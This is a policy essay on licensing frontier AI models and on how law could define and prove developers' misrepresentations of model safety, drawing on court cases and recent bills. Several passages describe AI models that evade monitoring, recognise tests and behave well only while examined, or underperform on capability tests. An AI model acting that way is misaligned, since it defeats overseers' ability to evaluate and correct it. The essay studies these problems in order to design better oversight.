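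A basic toxicity test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, and developers can test an AI model for particular dangerous skills in a similar way. But these tests can miss rare failures. If 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million similar attempts after release would succeed about a thousand times. Attackers would also concentrate on whatever worked, whereas patients aren't trying to make a drug harm them.

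A model can also change after approval, since users can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The July FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, and such a model could also undermine a test by behaving well only while someone was examining it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for each one. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, argued that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. Tests before release can therefore support a decision about particular capabilities, but not yet a general finding that a model is safe.

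A regulator's ability to judge the tests depends largely on its staff. The June 2026 draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), several times its present budget. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July version did too little to set up the body that would license verifiers. The 2024 CAIP bill would let its agency hire faster and pay up to 150 percent of normal government salaries in many posts. But it would bar anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the past three years from senior posts, which would exclude many of the people who know the newest models best.

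Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap, and checking a test is usually easier than inventing one. An official can rerun a sample of the developer's experiments or ask for the raw records. Relying on the applicant's own work is still risky. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the proposal appeared, but that figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

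Developers must also believe that the regulator could refuse them a permit. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) called the FDA the "world's most powerful regulatory agency" and traced much of that power to its reputation. Its reviewers had earned some of that reputation by rejecting drugs, most famously when Frances Kelsey rejected thalidomide, which was later found to cause birth defects. Companies plan their trials around what they expect FDA reviewers to accept, so the possibility of refusal affects a drug long before they apply for approval.

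A new AI agency would start without such a reputation. The export controls that removed two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest that the government is willing to act against a leading company, but one executive action is weak evidence of how a permit agency would behave under pressure. Without inspections, even a firm refusal would block only public release, because the company could still use the finished model internally. *Certified Safe* lists such unsanctioned use as the first of its major challenges.

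### Delay, favouritism and the advantage of size

Even an efficient agency could slow developers down considerably. A company that applied for training, weights and deployment permits one after another would wait up to 180 days if every panel took its full 60 days. The simplest remedy is to let the steps overlap. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator settle the deployment requirements while the model is training, and a company could apply for the weights permit then too. Overlap would not help with design changes in the middle of a training run, which would need a much quicker procedure. Some companies also object to scrutiny that falls short of a permit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing provisions in the June draft.

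Favouritism is harder to deal with because discretion is part of the design. Under the CAIP bill, a company could satisfy every technical requirement and still lose marks for its reputation. Zvi warned that an administration could use this to refuse a permit to Elon Musk or to keep out newcomers. He also saw that if the agency had to approve everyone who met the written rules, those rules would have to be strict enough to restrain a company looking for ways around them. Randomly chosen panels offer some protection, but the head of the agency appoints everyone in the pool. A better safeguard would be to limit "reputation" to documented conduct, such as earlier breaches of permit conditions, and to require written reasons for the score.

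Established companies would have an advantage even if the panel were honest, because they have old forecasts to compare with results, money for insurance and staff to fill in forms. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 naturally made some people suspicious of its motives. Legislators have noticed the danger, and in S. 5616 the U.S. Congress would declare that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

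The July FRONTIER Act would go further by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. This protects small firms but reduces safety somewhat, because a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would also be exempt.

Large companies can also weaken the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Incumbents may use permits to shut out rivals, as is often feared, but they may also get a system that rarely refuses anyone.

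### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. Such models would struggle to meet the CAIP bill's criteria for deployment, which include plans to trace how people use the system, keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, prevent risky modifications and shut it down if necessary. A developer can do none of these things once others have copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its good behaviour, so evidence that it is aligned soon loses its value. Zvi judged that open-weight models fail five of the eight considerations, and concluded that no high-concern model should have open weights.

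The bill does not ban such models outright. It would have the agency weigh the difficulty of withdrawing such a model against the benefits of open, collaborative development, and it rules out automatic decisions. Zvi dismissed this as inconsistent with the criteria. His argument is strong for a model with a known dangerous capability, but the high-concern tier also includes some models only because they are near the frontier. For those, a panel could ask what the model can do after experts have removed its safeguards and retrained it for the dangerous task. The missing controls matter less if the model still gives no serious help with that task, but the panel should refuse the application if it does.

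### Why the wording of the question matters

A permit form also creates a record of what the company told the government. If the form asks whether a system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, a company can answer yes on the basis of an optimistic but sincere opinion. If it asks how often the model disabled its monitoring in 500 specified tests, an investigator can compare the answer with the stored results. The same change works for other parts of the application:

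| Vague question | Precise question | What could contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights secure? | Who could copy the weights on 1 March, and what did the last penetration test find? | Access logs and the testers' report |
| Is the system robustly aligned? | In how many of these 500 tests did the model disable its monitoring? | Stored records of the tests |
| Do you understand how capabilities will develop? | What score do you forecast halfway through training, and what score did the model get? | The dated forecast and the measured score |

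A wrong forecast may be honest. But if a company predicts 20 percent, measures 35 and reports 20 to avoid stopping the run, it has made a false statement about something it measured. The application form should therefore have separate numerical entries for the prediction and the later result.

Precise questions cover only the dangers that someone thought to ask about. A company could answer 50 of them truthfully while knowing of a serious problem that none of them covers. An agency would still need to ask the broad question of why the company thinks its model is safe. A weak answer can be a good reason to refuse a permit, even if no prosecutor could prove the answer false.

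## What counts as misrepresenting a system's safety

A developer can mislead a regulator about its model without writing a false sentence. It can report three good tests and leave out a bad one, or answer a slightly different question from the one on the form. Whether the government can punish this depends largely on the wording of the statute, because American courts have refused to treat statements that are true but misleading as "false", even when the speaker may well have meant to mislead.

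### Six kinds of misrepresentation

The simplest kind of misrepresentation is a false statement of fact. For example, a company might write that outside testers never got past its model's safeguards, when its own records show they did 12 times.

A half-truth is accurate in every word but leaves the reader with the wrong idea. For example, "Our March tests found two failures" can be true but misleading if the company leaves out that its April tests found nine. An omission is silence about something the law requires the company to disclose. Without such a duty, silence is not a legal wrong. If neither the form nor any other rule requires a company to report stolen model weights, a company that keeps quiet about a theft has misstated nothing.

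An opinion such as "we believe the model is safe" can mislead if the company doesn't believe it, or if the company hasn't done the work a reader would expect to support it. A promise about the future can't be false on the day the company makes it, but the company can lie about what it intends. A developer that promises a filter in its application has lied if it never meant to build one, but has only broken its promise if it meant to and then ran out of money.

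Manipulated test results are harder to spot, because the reported score is a real measurement and the deception happened earlier. A developer might train a model to do badly on the questions that trigger regulation, or test it without the tools that customers will give it. In tests of safeguards, the developer wants a high score, so it might train the model on the exact attacks that the testers plan to use. A model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge. A developer that reports that score has been fooled and has not lied, but it should have to correct the report if it later finds out.

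### What two bills and a nuclear rule cover

The 2024 CAIP bill lists several separate offences, which Zvi summarised. Section 4(e) of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a single general prohibition. U.S. nuclear operators already follow a third approach, set out in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987, 10 CFR 50.9).

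| Kind of misrepresentation | 2024 CAIP bill | July FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | 10 CFR 50.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Yes, if knowing | Yes, if knowing | Yes, even if honest |
| Half-truth | Yes, as a knowingly misleading application | Yes, as a "false impression" | Yes, as incomplete information |
| Omission | Yes, as a knowingly incomplete application | Only if it conveys a false impression | Yes, if material |
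| Opinion not held or without basis | Not named | Probably, if the developer knows it misleads | Not named |
| Promise never meant to be kept | Yes, as a fraudulent claim about precautions | Not named | Not named |
| Manipulated test result | Yes, if meant to reduce scrutiny | Probably, as a "false impression" | Probably, as incomplete information |

The CAIP bill's list is the most complete, but it divides offences awkwardly. It treats a false application and a knowingly misleading one as separate offences of different seriousness, and Zvi was not sure how to distinguish them. Its rule on tests, as he describes it, applies to a developer that intentionally sabotages a benchmark score to reduce regulatory scrutiny. "Sabotage" suggests lowering a score, so the rule might not cover a developer that inflated its score on a test of safeguards. A drafter should cover both.

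Section 4(e) forbids a frontier developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in its transparency report. This applies to every subject the report must address, including the languages the model supports. The section doesn't require the falsehood to be important, so a developer that knowingly claimed support for a language the model can't handle would break the same rule as one that hid a failed weapons test.

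The rule exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith, provided it was also reasonable under the circumstances. This exception seems to add little, since a company that knows its statement is inaccurate will rarely be acting in good faith, and a company that doesn't know hasn't broken the rule. It might help a developer that deliberately rounded a figure or simplified a technical result for the public.

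The larger weakness is that section 4(e) applies only to transparency reports. It does not cover the incident reports due within 72 hours, or the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would have to send to the Commerce Department every three months. Nor does it cover what a developer tells its auditor or verifier, even though a senior official of the verification organisation must certify that the organisation's assessment is accurate and omits no material information. The bill's registration rule sets another standard, penalising "false information" about matters such as addresses and owners even if the developer did not know it was false. A permit law would be better with one rule for everything a developer tells the agency, its auditors or its verifiers.

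The nuclear rule is simpler and stricter. Whatever an applicant or licensee tells the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and so must the records the NRC requires it to keep. The rule doesn't include the word "knowingly", so an honest mistake is a violation. The eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, in Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, has nearly the same wording and also covers holders of permits and design certifications.

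Applicants and licensees must also notify the NRC, without being asked, within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for national defence and security, unless another rule already requires them to report it. A company breaks this rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so an AI developer under a similar rule could delay reporting by never deciding what a strange test result meant. The July FRONTIER Act handles this better for safety incidents, because its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Act has no similar duty to correct a transparency report that turns out to be wrong.

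An AI agency could adopt the nuclear standard for permit decisions. If a developer had given it wrong information, even innocently, the agency could reopen the application without accusing anyone of lying. Punishment could depend on narrower definitions of misrepresentation and on what the developer knew.

### Literally true answers

The most famous American case on evasive answers concerned Samuel Bronston, a film producer. His company, which had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962, sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964. At a hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked Bronston under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no, which was true by then. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had kept an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, on which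 he drew cheques for more than $180,000.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed a jury's conviction of Bronston for perjury. The perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston had only implied it. The Court thought an alert lawyer would have noticed that his answer did not fit the question and asked a follow-up. It did not matter that the jury thought he meant to mislead. *Perjury Cases*, a section of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, describes the same test, in which the jury considers whether the witness disbelieved his own answer.

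Two footnotes in *Bronston* bear on permit applications. One discusses the trial judge's example of a man who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times he went in, says five. He did enter five times, but the Supreme Court doubted that his answer was even technically true, because one has to judge an answer against the question it purports to answer. So if an AI agency asks how many ways around the safeguards the testers found, and the company writes "five" when they found 50, *Bronston* gives the company little help. In the other footnote, the Court noted that fraud law is tougher than perjury law on people who use true statements to create a false impression, because the speaker in a fraud usually chooses and arranges what to say, while in court the questioner mostly controls that.

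A permit application is somewhere in between. The agency writes the questions, but the company has weeks to compose its answers and nobody cross-examines it as it writes, so the reasons for leniency in *Bronston* are weaker here. But a more recent case suggests that it would be risky to assume a court would read "false" more broadly for that reason.

Patrick Daley Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took out three loans totalling $219,000 from a small local bank, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, a loan servicer sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. Thompson told the servicer, and later two contractors for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, that he had borrowed $110,000. Howe reports in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges* that Thompson conceded this might have been misleading but maintained that it wasn't false, because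 he had never said that $110,000 was all he owed.

Courts of appeals had disagreed about whether misleading statements could support convictions under a statute that makes it a crime to knowingly make a "false statement". Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Further Constricts Fraud Prosecutions With Thompson Decision* contrasts the Seventh Circuit, which allowed such convictions, with the Sixth, which did not. In March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Sixth. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a misleading statement can still be true. People have many words for shady statements, he wrote in a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*, but "only one of those words appears in the statute." Other federal laws do use "misleading", so Congress knew how to include it.

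Thompson did not necessarily win his case. The lower courts had thought a misleading statement was enough and, as Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* explains, never decided whether his statements were literally false. The Supreme Court sent the case back for them to consider that, and said that context matters. "I borrowed $110,000" means something different in casual conversation than in reply to a bill for more than twice as much. Howe reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the jury had already settled the point, since the trial judge had told jurors to convict only if the statements were false.

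If Congress wants a permit law to punish half-truths, it has to prohibit them explicitly. Section 4(e) does this with the phrase "false impression." Anthropic's proposed transparency rules would also do it by prohibiting "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about a developer's compliance with its safety framework. California and New York already have rules against materially false statements by frontier developers, according to the National Law Review and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

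Adding "misleading" has a drawback. The Court in *Bronston* worried that witnesses would not know how far they were responsible for an examiner's misunderstanding. A developer with the same uncertainty might send the agency too many qualifications and too much raw data, so that nobody could accuse it of leaving something out. Penalizing a developer only if it knew it was creating a false impression removes most of this danger, and the agency can remove some of the rest by asking precise questions and returning any response that doesn't answer them.

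### Opinions

Much of a permit application would consist of opinions about what a model might do. The closest authority is a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it said in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, pointing out that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that one contract carried a heightened legal risk.

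The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over an untrue statement of a material fact in such a filing. They can also sue over a missing fact if the law required it or if the other statements are misleading without it. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive.

The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Its example was a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor had brought out a sharper set a month earlier, she would have misstated a fact, even if she didn't know. If she had said she believed they had the highest resolution, and she did believe it, her statement would be true.

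However, a speaker who says "I believe" still asserts that she holds the belief. If she says she believes her televisions are the best but knows they are only second best, she is lying about her own state of mind. An opinion can also contain a factual claim. If she says she believes her televisions are the best "because we use a patented technology," she has also said that the company uses one, and a plaintiff can show that it doesn't.

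The part of *Omnicare* most relevant to AI safety concerns what an opinion implies. A reasonable investor may take a company's opinion to mean that it looked into the matter in some ordinary way. If the company did not, and did not disclose this, the opinion can mislead by omission. But the Supreme Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their opinions, because investors expect some contrary evidence and read an opinion together with the caveats around it. A developer that writes "we believe the model is safe" would not mislead merely by leaving out that one engineer disagreed, but it could mislead by leaving out that it had cancelled the safety tests.

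Criminal law shouldn't copy all of this, because the investors in *Omnicare* were suing a company under a rule that doesn't require bad intent. The case is more useful as a guide to writing the application form, which should require every opinion to be accompanied by who formed it, which tests that person relied on, and what significant results count against it. A developer with no basis for an opinion would then have to admit this or invent one, and an invented test is a false statement of fact. The drafter would also have to replace the reasonable investor with a more suitable reader, probably an official with technical training, who would understand "red-teaming" (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) to mean more than a few hours of casual testing.

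### Falsehoods that matter

Some false statements in an application will be trivial. Lawyers deal with this by requiring that a falsehood be material, and the leading definition of "material" comes from an immigration case. Juozas Kungys applied for an American visa in Germany in 1947 and became a citizen in 1954. In 1982 the government sued to revoke his citizenship, partly because he had given a false date and place of birth.

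In *Kungys v. US* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation is material if it had a natural tendency to affect the official decision, and that the government must prove this by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence. Kungys had lied about his date and place of birth when he applied for citizenship. The government had not shown that the true date and place were relevant to whether he qualified, or that they would predictably have led officials to some other relevant fact. The Court also rejected the government's argument that true answers would have exposed the same lies in his visa application, because the misrepresentation itself must tend to influence the decision.

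Federal prosecutors use the same test well beyond immigration. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 911. Materiality* cites it for false statements to public officials. The government does not have to show that the lie worked. In an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, the defendant, Chen, had been convicted over the entry date in an asylum application. He argued that nobody had proved when he really arrived, so nobody could say that the date on the form had misled the government. The court relied on *Kungys*, which requires only that a statement be capable of influencing the decision. Asylum seekers had to apply within a year of entering the country, so the date clearly mattered.

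In a permit system, a small error would often be material and a large one might not be. The CAIP bill, for example, requires training to stop at a benchmark score of 80 percent. A company that measures 81 and reports 79 is off by only two points, but the error allows a run to continue when it should have stopped. A company that measures 41 and reports 31 has told a bigger lie with less effect on that decision, although the lie might still be material if officials use the scores to predict when the system will reach 80. Even a false address for a data centre may be material if the true address would have led inspectors to a second, undeclared cluster of chips.

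Courts might not read a materiality requirement into a law that lacks one. In *United States v. Wells*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) held that the statute on false statements to banks, later used against Thompson, does not require the falsehood to be material, because its text does not mention materiality. This makes section 4(e)'s omission of materiality more significant. A permit law should expressly require materiality and define it by reference to the decisions of both the agency and any private verifier whose report the agency relies on. If the definition covered only the agency's decisions, a developer could argue that a lie to its verifier was not material because it never influenced an official decision.

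### One sentence, six sets of facts

Suppose a developer writes in its application that its model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. The usual way to check would be to have novices attempt a harmless laboratory planning task that resembles part of the real work, some with the model and some with only a search engine.

The company may never have run such an experiment, and the employee who wrote the sentence may have no idea whether it is true, though it might be true by luck. If the law punished only false statements, the government would probably have to test the model itself and show that the model does help. If the law also covered misleading statements, prosecutors could argue that a flat claim implies that somebody checked. Their case would be even easier if the form had asked for the date and result of the test, because the company would have had to leave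 the space blank or invent an answer.

Now suppose the company did run the experiment and the model failed. Of 50 novices with only a search engine, 5 completed the task, against 20 of the 50 who used the model. The company knew this when it applied. Its claim is then a false statement of fact, and all three texts in the table above would cover it if the company made it in a document to which they apply. The company's best defence is to dispute the word "meaningful", and it could argue that results on a stand-in task are weak evidence about real weapons. That defence would be weak if the company had written in its test plan beforehand that doubling the success rate would count as meaningful help.

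A third company tested an earlier version of its model, before the last stage of training, and 6 of 50 novices succeeded. It cited that result when it applied for a permit for the stronger final version. The number is accurate but describes a different model. If the company chose the weaker version to get a low score, it manipulated the test. If it ran out of time to test the final version and did not say so, it told a half-truth. The agency can avoid having to prove which of these happened by asking for a digital fingerprint of the weights the company tested and comparing it with the fingerprint of those in the application. A company that submitted the wrong fingerprint on purpose would be stating a plain falsehood.

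Selective reporting is probably the most tempting of the six. A company runs five experiments and reports only the ones in which the model gave no help. Suppose the model really is dangerous, and each experiment has a 30 percent chance of missing this. The chance that at least one of five independent experiments misses it is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A company that can pick its best result can therefore usually show a reassuring one, even for a dangerous model. Each number it reports is true, so after *Thompson* a law limited to "false" statements might not apply. The July FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the report to include the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk conducted under the developer's framework. But a company could label a test with a bad result exploratory and say it was never part of the framework. A permit form should ask for every test of the capability,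 whatever the company called it, including any it stopped early.

A fifth company sincerely believes its claim because it removed virology papers from the training data and its chief scientist assumes this was enough, though nobody tested the assumption. If the application says "we believe", then under the reasoning in *Omnicare* the company has not misstated a fact, but it may have misled by implying that it had looked into the matter properly. It has not violated section 4(e) either, since it didn't know that anything was wrong. If the model turns out to help, a rule like the nuclear one could treat the application as inaccurate regardless of sincerity. The best response is probably to refuse the permit until the company runs the test.

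Finally, the company writes that the model gives no meaningful help "because a filter will block dangerous questions before release". It has assigned no staff to the filter, set aside no money and never discussed how it would work. The promise misrepresents what the company currently intends, and the CAIP bill covers this directly by making it an offence to fraudulently claim planned precautions. Section 4(e) fits badly because the developer publishes its report at deployment, when the filter should already exist. When a company applies for a permit to train, nearly every safeguard is still a promise. The agency could make the filter a condition of the permit. If the company then released the model without it, prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone had intended a year earlier. Zvi notes that the CAIP bill has a separate offence for knowingly violating such conditions.

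### Is "safe" too vague to be false?

A developer accused of lying about safety could object that "safe" has no definite meaning. One engineer might call a model safe if it refuses nearly all dangerous requests, while another would insist on proof that nobody can retrain it. If the law punished companies for using the word in the wrong sense, they could not know in advance what they were allowed to say.

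This objection is fair against an offence of falsely calling a model safe, but much weaker against an offence concerning the facts behind that claim. A judge doesn't need a definition of safety to decide whether a company ran a test on 3 May, whether 20 people completed the task or 6, or whether the company told the agency about the second experiment. In *Omnicare* the Supreme Court made a similar distinction between puffery and a "determinate, verifiable statement" about a product. A claim about how many times a model disabled its monitoring is determinate in this sense, like a claim about a television's resolution.

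Legislators can also define some of the vague words. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with a biological weapon only if the help is not publicly available, and excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a frontier model. A form could define "meaningful help" similarly and name the test that measures it. Two competent teams may still disagree about what a result means, but that is a problem with proving misrepresentation rather than defining it.

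Some claims will remain too vague to prosecute, such as a claim that a model meets the bill's loose test for weighing benefits against risks. A drafter could specify that a bare conclusion about safety counts as a false statement only if the developer did not believe it. This would protect sincere developers, but it would also encourage less sincere ones to submit conclusions with as few facts as possible. The agency therefore needs the power to reject such an application as incomplete without first determining whether it is false.

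## When a safety claim can be proved false

A developer can make a precise, sincere claim about its model and still be wrong. Suppose a company writes that its model refused all 100 test requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, and that it therefore expects the model to refuse such requests after release. A month later, the model gives a user that help. The forecast was wrong, but the report of the test results is still true. To prove that the company made a false statement, a prosecutor would need evidence that it misreported the tests or didn't really expect the model to keep refusing, and the user's success is weak evidence of either.

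A flat statement that the model never gives dangerous help would be easier to disprove, since one counterexample is enough. Careful companies will therefore avoid flat statements, and most of an application will consist of test results and the conclusions drawn from them.

### Why an honest test can mislead

Tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss rare failures, so a perfect record does not necessarily mean that the company hid anything. If the model in the example gives dangerous help once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 61 percent chance (0.995^100) of refusing all 100 independent attempts.

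Results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a capability, an effort researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 10 percent of attempts. If the testers let it try ten times and count any success, the figure rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Better tools or clearer instructions could raise it further. A company that reports 10 percent and an outside tester who reports 65 percent may both be right, so the gap does not show that anyone lied. An application should state the number of attempts, the tools and the time the testers spent, because an investigator can check those.

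### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

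The study is also a good example of elicitation. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. But they asked the models directly and did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

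The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

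Test recognition therefore weakens a reassuring result, by an amount nobody can yet state precisely, but doesn't make it false. A company would be closer to telling a half-truth if it saw its model remark on the test in half the transcripts and left this out. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores beside safety results, and a permit form could require this. The form should also let a company or evaluator answer that a test was inconclusive. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

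### What an investigator can check

An investigator can establish whether a test took place, which version of the model it covered, how many attempts and which tools it involved, and what the logs recorded. Experts who accept every logged result can still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement.

There may still be evidence of whether a person believed the judgement they gave. If the company's chief scientist wrote to a colleague that the test was too easy to mean anything, and then signed an application that relied on it, the message is evidence of insincerity even if other scientists would defend the test.

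A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to separate fact from judgement. In a report on the risks from its models, published that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

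In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July. But it thought the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research, and that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how large the speedup was.

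None of this suggests an offence. The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true given the 1.97 figure, and Anthropic itself supplied the document that made the comparison possible. Nor could anyone prove whether the real number was above or below two. Brinsa reports that METR's later analysis of benchmark scores found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. An investigator could prove only what each version of the report contained and what the company's staff knew when they wrote it. A regulator that wants more than this should ask for the central estimate and the range around it, because a company asked only whether a number is above or below two can answer without revealing how close it is.

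Whether a safety claim can be proved false also depends on how the threshold is worded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Because the definition includes expectations, a company that says it has not met the threshold is partly describing its own forecasts, and an investigator could compare that statement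 with forecasts the company had written down.

A claim can also lack support without being false. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. These are good reasons for an agency to reject an argument or ask for more evidence, but they do not show that the conclusion was false.

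Complaints about missing safety reports are easier to check, since they depend mostly on dates. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its first model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company said it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the March release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a similar report, saying the model was not a frontier model. The disagreement was over whether a voluntary promise covered an experimental release or a model behind the frontier. A permit law could settle both points in its definitions.

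### Claims that stop being true

Some safety claims are true when a developer makes them but become false later. Suppose a company tells the agency in March that its model cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help. In June, a user connects the model to new tools and it plans one without that help, while the agency is still relying on the March claim. A law that punishes only false statements would not cover this, because the claim was true when the company made it and the company has made no new one, so the law needs a separate duty to correct claims that become false.

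A company can also discover that an earlier claim was wrong from the start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document METR reviewed, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic revised a previous risk assessment as a result. The earlier assessment may have been sincere, but if a permit had depended on it, the agency would have needed to know about the gap as soon as the company did.

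The July FRONTIER Act contains a duty of this kind, but places it on the licensed verifier. Under the U.S. House text, a verifier would have to send the government and the developer a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding of adequate protection no longer holds. The same deadline would apply if the verifier determined that its recommended fixes were no longer enough, or that something the developer said in its response to an assessment had become inaccurate or materially misleading. The verifier would also have to say whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The developer would then have seven days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier another seven to judge the plan. The developer would have to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Commerce Department within 21 days of receiving the report.

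Seven days is quick, but the period starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion. The developer will usually learn the facts first, and the bill requires it to give verifiers information "upon request". A verifier that doesn't know about a new test is unlikely to request the results. In the June example, the company could spend weeks studying the problem before the verifier heard of it. A better rule would require the developer to tell both the verifier and the agency within a short period after learning facts that make an earlier claim unreliable, even if it hasn't finished its analysis.

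A duty to correct also needs to give companies a reason to be honest. In a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, but noted that his praise assumed the company had not left out the worst. If every correction became evidence for a prosecution, companies would look less hard for their own mistakes. The law could protect a developer that promptly corrects an honest error, but it should not protect one that lied and came forward only after learning of an investigation.

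### Where the evidence would come from

Records are the most important source, because they show what the company knew before anyone had a reason to change the story. The July bill would require very large developers and their verifiers to keep each unredacted assessment, and the materials supporting it, for at least five years. This may leave a gap, because a test that contradicts an assessment, and that the company never showed its verifier, might not count as supporting material. A permit law should require developers to keep the logs of every test of a listed capability, including abandoned tests, along with a digital fingerprint of the model and the instructions the testers used.

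Auditors can find records that the company did not volunteer. Under the July bill, the auditor who checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework would get timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems. But the developer could forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who sees a damaging test result might later have only a memory of it. Requiring the company to keep a sealed copy of whatever the auditor inspected would solve this without letting the documents leave the building.

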